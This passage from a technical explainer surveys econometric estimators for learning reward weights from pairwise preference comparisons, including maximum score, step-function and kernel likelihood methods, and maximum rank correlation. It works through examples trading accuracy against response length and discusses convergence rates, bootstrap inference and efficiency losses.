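$$\max_{b,\,a}\ \sum_i a_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i\,(b\cdot z_i) \ge -M(1-a_i),\qquad a_i\in\{0,1\}.$$

The constraint forces a correct prediction when *a*ᵢ is 1, and the large constant *M* makes it irrelevant when *a*ᵢ is 0. A solver can prove that it has found the best weights, but the time this takes may grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

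The smoothed score has useful gradients but can still have several peaks, so the analyst should start the search from many points. The Bradley-Terry fit is a sensible one to include, because a search that accepts only improvements can't end with a lower smoothed score than it started with. *Local NLLS Estimation of Semiparametric Binary Choice Models* (Blevins and Khan, 2012) proposes a least-squares version that runs in standard statistical software and can be identical to an ordinary probit least-squares fit, and adds simple bias corrections.

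Walker (2024), in *A Bayesian Perspective on the Maximum Score Problem*, avoids maximization altogether. Under mild continuity conditions, the median assumption permits exactly the same win rates as a probit model whose noise can have any spread σ(*z*) for each set of feature differences:

$$P(\text{first response wins}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w\cdot z}{\sigma(z)}\right).$$

Walker places a flexible prior distribution (a Gaussian process) on the logarithm of σ², then samples the weights and the noise in turn. Every step draws from a standard distribution. Unlike maximum score, the method also estimates win rates, so an analyst could see which kinds of comparison are noisiest. It scales poorly to large preference datasets because it has to sample the noise levels of all comparisons jointly, and the computation needed to do this directly grows with the cube of the number of comparisons.

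### Confidence intervals

The usual way to measure uncertainty without a formula is the bootstrap. The analyst draws *n* comparisons from the data with replacement, recomputes the estimate, and repeats this many times. The spread of the new estimates around the original one usually approximates the estimator's error. Abrevaya and Huang showed in 2005 that this approximation is wrong for maximum score, however large the dataset.

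Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa (2020), in *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Asymptotics*, trace the bootstrap's failure to the shape of the score near its peak. The expected score is a smooth parabola around the true weights. The bootstrap treats the sample as the population, so it replaces this parabola with the sample score, a jagged step function. Within a distance of about 1/∛*n* from the peak, the jags are about as large as the parabola's fall. Both shrink at the same rate as *n* grows, so the jags never become negligible.

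Their remedy puts the parabola back:

1. Compute the maximum score estimate *ŵ* from the original data.
2. Estimate the matrix *H* that describes how sharply the expected score curves at its peak.
3. Draw a bootstrap sample with score *A*\*, and find the weights that maximize

$$A^*(b) - A_n(b) - \tfrac12\,(b-\hat w)^\top H\,(b-\hat w).$$

4. Repeat the third step, and use the spread of the results around *ŵ* to form confidence intervals.

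Subtracting *A*ₙ removes the jagged shape and leaves only the resampling noise, and the last term supplies the correct curvature. The analyst can estimate *H* by comparing the score at points a small distance from *ŵ*. An earlier version of the paper, *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Consistent Estimators* (Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa, 2017), finds that the best distance is proportional to *n*^(−1/7). It also offers another way to estimate *H*, using the second derivative of the smoothed score. The method is easy to program, but each repetition requires another difficult maximization.

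Subsampling also works. The analyst recomputes the estimate on many smaller subsets of the data and rescales the spread using the cube-root rate. For example, if the subsets have 1,000 comparisons and the full dataset has 64,000, the spread is divided by 4. Patra, Seijo and Sen (2018), in *A consistent bootstrap procedure for the maximum score estimator*, warn that the results depend heavily on the subset size, which is very difficult to choose well. They instead estimate a smooth density for the features and a smooth function for the win rates, and draw artificial datasets from those. This did better than the other bootstrap methods in their simulations, but it requires estimating a density over all the features, which becomes impractical when there are more than a few.

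For very large datasets, *A Massive Data Framework for M-Estimators with Cubic-Rate* proposes splitting the data into groups and averaging their estimates. Averaging helps because a cube-root estimator loses relatively little precision when it has less data. In the accuracy example, the average of 64 groups of 1,000 comparisons has a standard deviation of 41/8, or about 5 words, compared with 10 for one estimate from all 64,000. The average is also approximately normal. Averaging does not reduce bias, though, so the number of groups must not grow too quickly with the size of the dataset.

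The smoothed estimator is also approximately normal, and the ordinary bootstrap works for it (*Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics*, 2018). But the normal approximation alone can be poor. *Bootstrap Critical Values for Tests Based on the Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator* (Horowitz, 1996) reports that the true false-alarm rates of the usual tests can differ greatly from their nominal rates at common sample sizes. In simulations, bootstrap critical values essentially eliminated these large errors. The theory requires a bandwidth smaller than the one that minimizes the estimator's error, so that bias does not shift the confidence intervals.

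Patra and colleagues add that the standard bias corrections for the smoothed estimator work badly when the noise varies with the features. Such noise is the main reason for avoiding a common link. *Improving the Efficiency and Robustness of the Smoothed Maximum Score Estimator* combines estimates from several bandwidths and choices of *K*, so the result depends less on any one choice.

The test by Adam Rosen and Takuya Ura in *Finite Sample Inference for the Maximum Score Estimand* checks one proposed set of weights at a time. It needs no large-sample approximation, bandwidth or estimate of the weights. If the proposed weights are correct, the higher-scoring response in each pair wins with probability at least one half, so in any group of pairs the higher-scoring responses should win at least as often as fair coins land heads. The groups must not depend on the annotators' choices.

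Suppose the analyst of the 1,000 comparisons tests a value of 600 words when the true value is 400. About 219 pairs have between 400 and 600 extra words. If 600 were correct, the more accurate response would be the better one in all of them, but it wins only about 84. Tossing a fair coin 219 times would give 84 or fewer heads less than once in 2,000 attempts. The actual test searches many groups for the worst shortfall and compares it with the worst shortfall in simulated coin tosses, so it requires stronger evidence than a test of one group chosen in advance. Every set of weights that passes belongs to the confidence region. With many weights, checking enough candidates to map the region takes a lot of computation.

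### Many features

Mukherjee and colleagues show that when the number of weights *k* is small relative to the number of comparisons *n*, the maximum score estimator's error is at most proportional to the cube root of *k*/*n*, apart from a logarithmic factor. To keep the ratio of ten weights to 1,000 comparisons, a model with one weight for each of LLaMA 7B's 4,096 activations would need 409,600 comparisons. The result also requires that any change in the direction of the weights alters the predicted winner in a proportional share of pairs. Activations that hardly vary independently of one another could violate this condition.

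The error is also smaller when fewer pairs divide annotators almost evenly. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that the share of pairs with a win rate within *t* of one half is at most *Ct*. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error is then proportional to the larger of (*kC*²/*n*)^(1/3) and *k*/*n*. If annotators favour the better response by a clear margin even when the reward difference is tiny, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, faster than the root-*n* rate.

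When there are more features than comparisons, estimation is possible only if most weights are zero. Mukherjee and colleagues maximize the score minus a penalty that grows with the number of nonzero weights, and prove that, with high probability, the selected features include all the relevant ones. This estimator is even harder to compute than the ordinary one because it requires searching over subsets of features as well as weights.

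Their simulations therefore use approximations. When comparisons far outnumbered features and the noise varied between pairs, a support vector machine did better than logistic regression. A support vector machine is a linear classifier that penalizes predictions by how far they fall on the wrong side of a margin. With more features than comparisons, a method that gradually follows a smoothed score did slightly better than the support vector machine but took longer. Both methods replace the score with a function that is easier to optimize, so neither necessarily finds the weights with the highest score.

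### ReLU and neural-network versions

Chen, Gao and Wen (2025), in *ReLU-Based and DNN-Based Generalized Maximum Score Estimators*, replace the steps with rectified linear units (ReLUs), which are common in neural networks. A ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, written [*t*]₊ = max(*t*, 0). The method has two stages. The first estimates *h*(*z*), the first response's win rate minus one half, by flexible regression. The second chooses weights of length 1 that maximize the average of

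$$\Big[\,h(z) - [-b\cdot z]_+\Big]_+ + \Big[-h(z) - [\,b\cdot z\,]_+\Big]_+ .$$

If the weights give a higher reward to the response that the estimated majority prefers, the pair contributes that majority's margin, |*h*(*z*)|. If they give a higher reward to the other response, the contribution falls by the size of the predicted difference, but not below zero. Suppose the first response wins 70 percent of the time, so that *h*(*z*) is 0.2. The pair contributes 0.2 for any positive predicted difference, 0.15 for a difference of −0.05, and 0 for −0.3. Small changes in the weights now have small effects on the criterion, and standard gradient methods can maximize it.

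The estimator is approximately normal and can achieve the same rate as the smoothed estimator, *n*^(−*s*/(2*s*+1)). The theorem for this rate uses a kernel or series regression in the first stage and requires *s*, the order of smoothness, to exceed the number of features. A reward model built directly on thousands of activations would need thousands of orders of smoothness, so the theorem offers little assurance for such a model.

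Chen and colleagues also build the criterion into a neural network. One part of the network learns *h*(*z*), and a final layer combines it with the weights, so ordinary deep-learning software can train both together. The reward is still linear in the features. Making it a neural network too would bring back the identification problem of flexible rewards.

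## Estimating the reward and the noise curve together

Maximum score estimation relies mainly on pairs that divide annotators almost evenly. If the same link function holds for every pair, lopsided results are informative too. Suppose again that a point of accuracy is worth 400 words but no two responses differ by more than 300 words, so the majorities show only that a point is worth more than 300. With a common link, the analyst can instead look for pairs with equal win rates. Under logistic noise and the earlier weights, a response that is one point more accurate and 300 words longer wins 62 percent of the time, as does a response that is equally accurate and 100 words shorter. Equal win rates imply equal reward differences, so a point is worth 300 + 100 = 400 words.

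The matching requires the reward differences of pairs with a one-point advantage to overlap with those of pairs without one. If a point were worth more than 600 words, every pair with the advantage would have a larger reward difference than every pair without it. No win rates would match, and the analyst would again have only a bound.

Econometricians have developed several estimators that do this matching automatically. For any candidate weights, they compute the predicted reward difference of each comparison and fit a curve of win rate against predicted difference. With the wrong weights, pairs whose true reward differences are unequal can get the same predicted difference, so the curve predicts the choices less well. The estimators differ in how they fit the curve and measure its accuracy. Because the curve is unknown, the analyst also has to fix the scale of the weights, here by using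 one word as the unit of reward.

### Cosslett's step function

Cosslett's *Distribution-Free Maximum Likelihood Estimator of the Binary Choice Model* (1983) maximizes the likelihood over both the weights and every possible noise distribution. For fixed weights, the best curve is a step function, which the pool adjacent violators algorithm finds exactly. As in Yamasaki's plot of win rates, the analyst sorts the comparisons by predicted difference and averages neighbours wherever the rate falls. The starting values are 1 for each win and 0 for each loss.

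In each of these six comparisons, the first response is more accurate and longer. Under the candidate weights, one point of accuracy is worth 400 words.

| Pair | Accuracy gap (points) | Extra words | Predicted difference (words) | First response | Fitted win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 700 | −300 | Loses | 0 |
| B | 2 | 950 | −150 | Wins | 1/3 |
| C | 1 | 450 | −50 | Loses | 1/3 |
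| D | 1 | 350 | 50 | Loses | 1/3 |
| E | 2 | 620 | 180 | Wins | 1 |
| F | 2 | 500 | 300 | Wins | 1 |

The rate rises from A to B but falls from 1 at B to 0 at C, so the algorithm merges B and C at 1/2. D's rate of 0 is below 1/2, so D joins the group, which now has one win in three. The rate doesn't fall again at E or F. The fitted curve gives the observed choices a probability of 1/3 × 2/3 × 2/3 = 0.148.

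If a point were worth 200 words instead of 400, the order would be B, A, C, E, D, F. Pooling would give a rate of 1/3 to B, A and C, 1/2 to E and D, and 1 to F. The likelihood would fall to 0.037, so 400 words fits the choices better.

The search alternates between proposing weights and refitting the curve. Refitting at every step is essential because the curve is a step function. It is flat almost everywhere, so if it were held fixed, a small change in the weights would usually leave the likelihood unchanged. Even with refitting, the likelihood changes only when two comparisons swap places in the order. Gradient methods therefore fail, as they do with maximum score, and an exact search becomes impractical with many weights.

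For reward data, the analyst can enter each comparison twice, once in each order. This makes the curve symmetric, so that equally good responses each win half the time. The analyst should still count each comparison only once when computing standard errors.

Cosslett's method needs no bandwidth or other tuning, and he proved that its estimates of the weights and the curve are consistent. The convergence rate is harder to establish. Groeneboom and Hendrickx (2016), in *Current status linear regression*, report an upper bound on the error that shrinks at the cube-root rate, and call it an open question whether the weights converge at the root-*n* rate. The same question arises for least-squares estimates of the weights and the increasing curve. *Least squares estimation in the monotone single index model* (2016) proves a cube-root rate for these estimates but notes that the slow rate may come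 from the method of proof. Balabdaoui and Groeneboom (2020), in *Profile least squares estimators in the monotone single index model*, still list the root-*n* question as unresolved and mention a conjecture, based on simulations, that the error shrinks as *n*^(−9/20).

The difficulty is that the fitted curve is rough, which seems to add an error of order *n*^(−2/3) to the likelihood. Near the true weights, the expected likelihood falls only with the square of the error δ in the weights. The argument can therefore rule out only errors with δ² above about *n*^(−2/3), or δ above about *n*^(−1/3).

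Groeneboom and Hendrickx avoid the problem by keeping the step function but choosing the weights with a score equation. In Balabdaoui and Groeneboom's version, the analyst minimizes

$$\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \big[\,y_i-\hat F_b(b\cdot z_i)\,\big]\,z_i\Big\|^2 ,$$

where *y*ᵢ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *F̂*_*b* is the increasing curve fitted for weights *b*. A Bradley-Terry fit solves the same kind of equation with the logistic curve in place of *F̂*_*b*. The expected average inside the bars changes in proportion to δ rather than δ², so an extra error of order *n*^(−2/3) is negligible beside the ordinary sampling error of order *n*^(−1/2). Balabdaoui and Groeneboom prove that this estimator converges at the root-*n* rate and is approximately normal, again without a tuning parameter. Their conditions include a smooth density for the features on a bounded, convex region, which yes-or-no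 features do not satisfy.

### Smooth curves

A smooth curve makes the search easier because its predictions change gradually with the weights. Ichimura (1991), in *Semiparametric Least Squares (SLS) and Weighted SLS Estimation of Single-Index Models*, predicts each choice from the other comparisons with similar predicted differences:

$$\hat G_{-i}(b)=\frac{\sum_{j\ne i} y_j\,k\big((b\cdot z_j-b\cdot z_i)/h\big)}{\sum_{j\ne i} k\big((b\cdot z_j-b\cdot z_i)/h\big)} .$$

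The kernel *k* gives more weight to closer comparisons, and the bandwidth *h* controls how wide a range the average covers. In the six-comparison example, a kernel that counts everything within 150 words equally would predict one half for pair C, because B and D had one win and one loss. The average leaves out comparison *i* because otherwise the analyst could shrink *h* until every prediction matched its own outcome. If the data contain each comparison in both orders, the average must leave out both copies.

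Ichimura's estimator chooses the weights that minimize the average of (*y*ᵢ − *Ĝ*₋ᵢ)², excluding regions with too few comparisons. It is consistent if the curve is smooth and not constant, the features are not collinear, at least one continuous feature has a nonzero weight, and the predicted differences overlap enough. This is less demanding than Manski's condition that one feature difference can take any value. The estimator does not require the curve to increase, so reversing the signs of all the weights gives an equally good fit with a mirrored curve. The analyst should choose the signs for which the win rate rises with the predicted difference.

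The estimator converges at the root-*n* rate and is approximately normal in large samples. Its large-sample distribution is the same for every bandwidth in the permitted range, so it gives no basis for choosing one. One practical method minimizes the squared error over the weights and the bandwidth *h* together, and Ichimura studied it with Wolfgang Härdle and Peter Hall. When *h* is restricted to multiples of *n*^(−1/5), the chosen bandwidth approaches the best one for estimating the curve.

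Klein and Spady (1993), in *An Efficient Semiparametric Estimator for Binary Response Models*, use the likelihood instead of squared error. Their estimator maximizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^n \tau_i\Big[\,y_i\log \hat G_{-i}(b)+(1-y_i)\log\big(1-\hat G_{-i}(b)\big)\Big],$$

where τᵢ is 0 for comparisons in regions with too little data and 1 otherwise. The estimator converges at the root-*n* rate, is approximately normal, and has the smallest variance that is generally possible when the link is unknown. *U-Processes in the Analysis of a Generalized Semiparametric Regression Estimator* (2009) covers its convergence and Ichimura's in a single proof.

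The estimator is harder to tune than its formula suggests. Hjertstrand, Proctor and Westerlund (2025), in *A Simplified Klein–Spady Estimator for Binary Choice Models*, explain that the original theory requires a fourth-order kernel, which takes some negative values to reduce smoothing bias. The estimated win rate can then fall below 0 or rise above 1, leaving the logarithms in the formula undefined. The bandwidth must also shrink faster than *n*^(−1/8) but more slowly than *n*^(−1/6). If the number of comparisons grows from 1,000 to 64,000, the bandwidth should shrink by a factor of between 1.7 and 2, but these rates do not determine what it should be at 1,000. Many researchers use an ordinary kernel instead, even though the original proof does not cover it.

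The likelihood can also have saddle points and several peaks, and Hjertstrand and colleagues quote applied researchers who abandoned the estimator because the search did not converge. But the formula for the curve in the replacement Hjertstrand and colleagues propose averages over the features of the other comparisons without using the choices, so it describes how the predicted differences are distributed instead of how often responses win. The smoothed likelihood in Cosslett (2005), *Efficient Estimation of Semiparametric Models by Smoothed Maximum Likelihood*, may be safer. It is easier to maximize than the step-function version and is efficient when the noise is independent of the features.

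Computation is a further obstacle for preference data. Each evaluation of a kernel estimator's objective needs a kernel weight for every pair of comparisons, or about a million weights for 1,000 comparisons and four billion for 64,000. A kernel that is zero beyond a short distance reduces the work, because the analyst can sort the predicted differences and average only over neighbours.

### Why errors in the curve matter little

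A kernel or step-function estimate of the curve converges more slowly than the root-*n* rate, but the weights can still reach that rate. The reason is that the curve adjusts whenever the weights change. Suppose the weights move from the true *w* to *w* + δ. The predicted difference for a pair changes by δ·*z*. Among pairs with the same true difference *T* = *w*·*z*, the average change is δ·*E*[*z* | *T*], and the refitted curve absorbs this average. To a first approximation, the predicted win rate changes only by

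$$F'(T)\;\delta\cdot\big(z-E[z\mid T]\big).$$

The estimating equation for the weights therefore multiplies each prediction error by the deviation of the features from their mean given the reward difference. Now suppose the curve is wrong by *e*(*T*). Its effect on the equation is

$$E\Big[\,a(T)\,e(T)\,\big(z-E[z\mid T]\big)\Big]=0,$$

where *a*(*T*) is whatever weight the method gives to comparisons at that difference. The expectation is zero because the deviations average zero at every value of *T*.

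For example, suppose the curve is three percentage points too high at a reward difference of 0.5. It then overstates the win rate by three points both for a response that is more accurate but longer than its competitor and for one that is equally accurate but shorter, if each has a reward advantage of 0.5. These errors push the estimated trade-off between accuracy and length in opposite directions and cancel on average.

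The remaining error is mainly a product of two errors, such as the error in the curve and the error in its slope. With a bandwidth proportional to *n*^(−1/5), the error in the curve is typically of order *n*^(−2/5) and the error in its slope is of order *n*^(−1/5). Their product is of order *n*^(−3/5), which shrinks faster than the sampling error of order *n*^(−1/2).

A Bradley-Terry fit lacks this protection because its equation multiplies prediction errors by the features themselves, so an error in the curve can shift the weights. Kallus builds the same protection into one of the policy-learning methods, so that method behaves, to first order, as if the link were known.

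### The price of not knowing the link

The information matrix measures how much one comparison reveals about the weights, and its inverse divided by *n* gives the smallest possible large-sample variance. With a known link, it is

$$I_{\text{known}}=E\big[\,q(T)\,zz^\top\big],\qquad q(T)=\frac{F'(T)^2}{F(T)\,[1-F(T)]} .$$

The factor *q* is the information one choice gives about the reward difference. For the logistic curve it equals *F*(1 − *F*), which is 0.25 at a reward difference of 0 and 0.045 at a difference of 3.

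With an unknown link, only the deviations from the conditional mean remain informative:

$$I_{\text{unknown}}=E\Big[\,q(T)\,\big(z-E[z\mid T]\big)\big(z-E[z\mid T]\big)^{\!\top}\Big].$$

The corresponding lower limit on the variance is called the semiparametric efficiency bound. Cosslett derived such bounds for binary choice in *Efficiency Bounds for Distribution-free Estimators of the Binary Choice and Censored Regression Models* (1987), and compared them with the bounds for a known distribution to measure how much information is lost when the distribution is unknown. Klein and Spady's estimator attains the semiparametric bound.

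The second matrix contains no information about the scale of the weights, since *w*·*z* = *T* never deviates from its own mean given *T*. The relevant comparison is therefore with how precisely Bradley-Terry estimates the direction of the weights when it also has to estimate their scale. Changing the scale changes every predicted difference in proportion to *T*. Bradley-Terry can learn the direction only from the part of the features that no multiple of *T* can imitate:

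$$I_{\text{BT}}=E\big[\,q(T)\,(z-cT)(z-cT)^\top\big],\qquad c=\frac{E[q(T)\,T\,z]}{E[q(T)\,T^2]} .$$

An unknown link can imitate any function of *T*, not just a multiple. Write *m*(*T*) for *E*[*z* | *T*]. The cross terms vanish, and subtracting one matrix from the other leaves

$$I_{\text{BT}}-I_{\text{unknown}}=E\Big[\,q(T)\,\big(m(T)-cT\big)\big(m(T)-cT\big)^{\!\top}\Big].$$

If the mean of the features is proportional to the reward difference, so that *m*(*T*) = *cT*, the loss is zero. Elliptical feature differences centred at zero satisfy this condition. An efficient link-free estimator then finds the direction of the weights as precisely as Bradley-Terry in large samples, even if Bradley-Terry is exactly right. But a link-free estimator is also least needed in this case, because with elliptical features Bradley-Terry finds the right direction under any common link.

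The earlier example, in which the more accurate response is up to 800 words longer, also has no loss, even though its features are not elliptically distributed. This is because, after shuffling, the average differences in accuracy and length are proportional to the reward difference. For pairs with a reward difference of *t*, they are *t*/4 and −100*t* words. With 1,000 comparisons, an efficient link-free estimator has the same typical error as Bradley-Terry, well below that of either maximum score estimator.

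Other distributions of length produce a loss. The table gives large-sample errors for 1,000 shuffled comparisons with logistic noise, where a point is worth 400 words. Lengths are spread evenly within each range in the second and third rows.

| Extra words of the more accurate response | Error of Bradley-Terry (words) | Error with unknown link (words) | Extra variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency falls steadily from 0 to 800 | 15.0 | 15.0 | 0% |
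| 45% below 200, 50% from 200 to 600, 5% above 600 | 16.2 | 16.8 | 7% |
| 45% from 200 to 400, 45% from 600 to 800, 5% in each remaining range | 14.9 | 24.2 | 165% |

The large loss in the last row occurs because pairs with the same reward difference mostly have the same features. At a reward difference of 0.5, for example, the better response is more accurate and 300 words longer in 90 percent of pairs. Only the other 10 percent, where it is less accurate and 500 words shorter, provide a contrast. Bradley-Terry can also compare pairs at different reward differences because it assumes a logistic noise curve, but those comparisons are reliable only if the assumption is correct.

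An estimator can also lose precision by weighting comparisons poorly. The variance of a choice, *F*(1 − *F*), is larger near an even split, but ordinary least squares weights all comparisons equally. In the first row, this would give it about 4 percent more variance than the bound. Ichimura proves that least squares attains the bound with the right weights, but the weights have to be estimated. Maximum likelihood applies them automatically. The score equation based on the step function needs no weights when the noise is logistic, because *F*′ then equals *F*(1 − *F*) and the two factors cancel. Its estimator therefore attains the bound under Bradley-Terry. For other noise it generally doesn't, but Groeneboom and Hendrickx found only a small difference in their experiments.

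### Performance in simulations

Klein and Spady's simulations suggest "only modest efficiency losses" relative to maximum likelihood with a known noise distribution. *Finite Sample Performance of Semiparametric Binary Choice Estimators* likewise finds that Klein and Spady's estimator and Ichimura's show a moderate loss when the standard model is correct but outperform probit and logit when it is wrong.

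Ichimura gives more detailed results for a model with two features and true weights of −2 and 1. The next table shows the root-mean-square error in the estimated ratio of the weights. Probit is the correct model when the noise is normal. Each of the other noise distributions is a mixture of a narrow and a wide normal distribution.

| Features | Noise | Probit | Ichimura | Smoothed likelihood (two versions) | Maximum score |
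|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.43, 0.31 | 0.76 |
| Normal | Skewed mixture | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.70, 0.47 | 1.27 |
| Exponential | Normal | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.53, 0.39 | 1.29 |
| Exponential | Symmetric mixture | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.84, 0.73 | 1.87 |
| Exponential | Skewed mixture | 1.24 | 0.69 | 1.01, 1.38 | 1.64 |

With normal features and noise, Ichimura's estimator has about 2.4 times the variance of probit, although large-sample theory predicts little or no loss for a well-weighted estimator. Some of the gap may come from how the simulations were run. Cosslett produced the other estimators' results in an earlier study with different random numbers. His search began between −2.5 and −1.5, close to the true value of −2, while Ichimura's covered −50 to 50. One version of the smoothed likelihood came within 7 percent of probit's error, so a loss this large isn't inevitable.

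Estimating the curve clearly helps only in the last row, where the features and noise are both skewed. In preference data, shuffling the responses makes both distributions symmetric, so an analyst should expect a smaller benefit than in this row. The row with a symmetric mixture is closer to preference data, and there probit and Ichimura's estimator perform almost equally well.

Estimating the curve also adds tuning and search problems that the efficiency bound does not account for. An analyst can detect many of them by starting the search from a Bradley-Terry fit, trying several bandwidths and checking that the weights remain stable. A rank-based alternative avoids fitting the curve but is less efficient.

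### Noise that depends on more than the reward difference

All these estimators require the win rate to depend on the pair only through the reward difference. The noise may change with that difference, for instance if annotators pay less attention when two responses are almost equally good. But if other features affect the noise, the estimators can converge to the wrong weights, even when the better response always wins a majority.

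Suppose accuracy is hard to check, so the noise is twice as large when two responses differ by a point of accuracy as when they are equally accurate. A point is still worth 400 words. When the more accurate response is 300 words longer, its reward advantage is 0.5, but the doubled noise reduces its win rate from 62 to 56 percent. Among equally accurate responses, one that is 50 words shorter also wins 56 percent of the time. An analyst who assumes the same link for both kinds of pairs would therefore conclude that a point is worth 300 + 50 = 350 words.

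The error is larger when the two responses have the same length. The more accurate one wins 73 percent of the time, which is also how often a response beats an equally accurate one that is 200 words longer, so a point of accuracy appears to be worth 200 words. No single value fits all the pairs, and an estimator that assumes a common link returns an intermediate value. If the more accurate response is the shorter one as often as the longer one, the estimate will be well below 400.

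Maximum score estimation doesn't have this problem, because the majority still switches at 400 words despite the extra noise. However, it converges only at the cube-root rate.

An analyst who can identify the source of the extra noise may be able to avoid that rate, for example by fitting a separate curve to each group of pairs while using the same weights for all of them. Among the pairs that differ in accuracy, a more accurate response that is 300 words longer wins 56 percent of the time, and so does a less accurate response that is 500 words shorter. If a point of accuracy is worth *v* words, the two advantages are *v* − 300 and 500 − *v*. The win rates match, so the advantages must be equal, which gives *v* = 400. The same approach works when coding prompts are noisier than medical ones. It fails if the noise still varies within the groups in ways unrelated to the reward difference, and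 each curve has less data than a single curve would.

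## Estimating by ranking comparisons against each other

Under the common-link assumption, the larger the reward difference, the more likely the first response is to win. An analyst can use this fact without estimating the link. Take one comparison that the first response won and another that it lost, and call the two a pairing. Good weights should usually give the won comparison the larger reward difference. The maximum rank correlation estimator, which the econometrician Aaron Han introduced in *Non-parametric analysis of a generalized regression model* (1987), picks the weights that order the most pairings correctly. With *n*₁ won and *n*₀ lost comparisons, it maximizes

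$$R_n(b)=\frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i\ \text{won}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{lost}}\mathbf 1\big[\,b\cdot z_i> b\cdot z_j\,\big].$$

This share equals the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUC, a standard measure of how well a score separates two classes. For each cutoff on the fitted reward difference, the ROC curve plots the share of won comparisons above the cutoff against the share of lost comparisons above it. Perfect separation gives an area of 1, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

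### Five comparisons

Let *v* be the number of extra words that offset one point of accuracy. The true value is again 400. The table gives each fitted reward difference, measured in words.

| Comparison | Accuracy gap (points) | Extra words | First response | Fitted difference | At *v* = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50 | Wins | *v* − 50 | 350 |
| B | 1 | 300 | Loses | *v* − 300 | 100 |
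| C | 0 | −200 | Wins | 200 | 200 |
| D | 0 | −250 | Loses | 250 | 250 |
| E | 2 | 500 | Wins | 2*v* − 500 | 300 |

Three wins and two losses make six win-loss pairs. At 400 words, only one pair is in the wrong order, because C, a win, has a smaller fitted difference than D, a loss. The AUC is therefore 5/6, or 0.83. The ROC curve rises to 2/3 as the cutoff passes A and E, moves halfway across at D, rises to 1 at C, and moves the rest of the way across at B, so the area under it is also ½ × 2/3 + ½ × 1 = 5/6.

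| Value of a point (words) | Correctly ordered pairings |
|---|---|
| Below 200 | 2 |
| 200 to 300 | 3 |
| 300 to 375 | 4 |
| 375 to 500 | 5 |
| Above 500 | 4 |

The estimate is any value between 375 and 500 words. On the same data, maximum score would choose a value between 250 and 300, which correctly predicts four of the five winners. C and D don't affect that choice, because their predicted winners are the same for every *v*, but the rank correlation uses them as reference points for the other comparisons.

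Kallus recommends a version that uses more pairings when the link is symmetric, as it is after shuffling. Reversing a comparison turns a win for the first response into a loss with the opposite reward difference, so two wins can also form a pairing. The five comparisons then give ten pairings, and *v* = 400 orders eight of them correctly. Kallus likens this to having twice the data, but any benefit is limited to small datasets. In large samples, each comparison has the same influence on the estimate in both versions, so the variance is the same.

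### Why the true weights have the highest expected AUC

Take two comparisons with true reward differences *d*₁ > *d*₂ and any strictly increasing link *F*. The chance that the first response wins comparison 1 and loses comparison 2, minus the chance of the opposite result, is

$$F(d_1)\,[1-F(d_2)]-F(d_2)\,[1-F(d_1)]=F(d_1)-F(d_2)>0 .$$

When one comparison is a win and the other a loss, the win therefore more likely has the larger true difference. The true weights predict the more likely result in every pairing, so no other weights can have a higher expected AUC. *Moment Maximal Inequalities for U-processes*, a course handout, gives essentially this proof. Kallus extends it to nonlinear rewards, showing that a reward function reaches the highest AUC only if the true reward difference is a nondecreasing function of the fitted one.

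The AUC also determines the signs of the weights, which Ichimura's least-squares estimator does not. Reversing every sign changes an AUC of 0.8 to 0.2.

The consistency proof for linear rewards requires a continuous feature much like the one in Manski's conditions. Without such a feature, the method still narrows the weights to a set that contains the true ones, according to *Exact Computation of Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator* (Shin and Todorov, 2020).

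Han's method also works for graded judgments. If annotators grade on a scale from "much worse" to "much better", the analyst can pair any two comparisons with different grades. The comparison with the better grade should have the larger reward difference, and the analyst doesn't have to assign numerical values to the grades.

### Why a step function can give the root-*n* rate

Like the maximum score, the rank correlation is a step function of the weights. But Sherman (1993), in *The Limiting Distribution of the Maximum Rank Correlation Estimator*, proved that its maximizer converges at the root-*n* rate and is approximately normal.

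Maximum score compares every fitted reward difference with a single threshold, zero, while the rank correlation compares each difference with the fitted differences of all the lost comparisons and so averages over many thresholds.

In the earlier example of 1,000 comparisons, where one response is a point more accurate and up to 800 words longer, raising *v* from 400 to 420 flips about 25 predictions under maximum score and leaves the other 975 unchanged. Under the rank correlation, after shuffling, each comparison changes places with only about 2 percent of the others on average, so its contribution to the criterion changes only slightly.

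An error of δ generally changes each comparison's contribution by an amount proportional to δ, as with a smooth likelihood. The expected criterion again falls in proportion to δ², because a fraction of roughly δ of the pairings change order and the win probabilities in those pairings differ by about δ. The error therefore shrinks at the root-*n* rate.

This argument treats each comparison's contribution as an average over all possible partners, but the data contain only *n* − 1 partners. Sherman handled the discrepancy with the Hoeffding decomposition, which splits the criterion into three parts: its expected value, an average with one term per comparison, and a remainder that depends on pairings. About *n*²δ pairings change order, and their leftover errors are uncorrelated, so the remainder is of order √δ/*n*. When δ is about 1/√*n*, the remainder is of order *n*^(−5/4), which is smaller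 than the other terms' order of 1/*n*. *On Rank Estimators in Increasing Dimensions* (Fan, Han and colleagues, 2019) describes the pairwise form of the criterion as smoothing it from within.

The faster rate depends on the common-link assumption. Under the median assumption alone, zero is the only threshold at which the win rate is known to be one half for every pair of responses, so other thresholds can mislead.

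### The variance and the efficiency loss

With one weight fixed to set the scale, Sherman's result for the remaining weights is

$$\sqrt n\,(\hat w-w)\ \to\ N\big(0,\;V^{-1}\Delta V^{-1}\big).$$

The matrix *V* measures how sharply the expected criterion curves at its peak, and Δ is the variance of one comparison's contribution to the slope. Write *T* for the true reward difference, *g* for its density across comparisons, and *z̃* = *z* − *E*[*z* | *T*] for the deviation of the features from their mean at that difference. For two-way choices, the matrices are

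$$V=-E\big[g(T)\,F'(T)\,\tilde z\tilde z^\top\big],\qquad \Delta=E\big[g(T)^2F(T)\,[1-F(T)]\,\tilde z\tilde z^\top\big].$$

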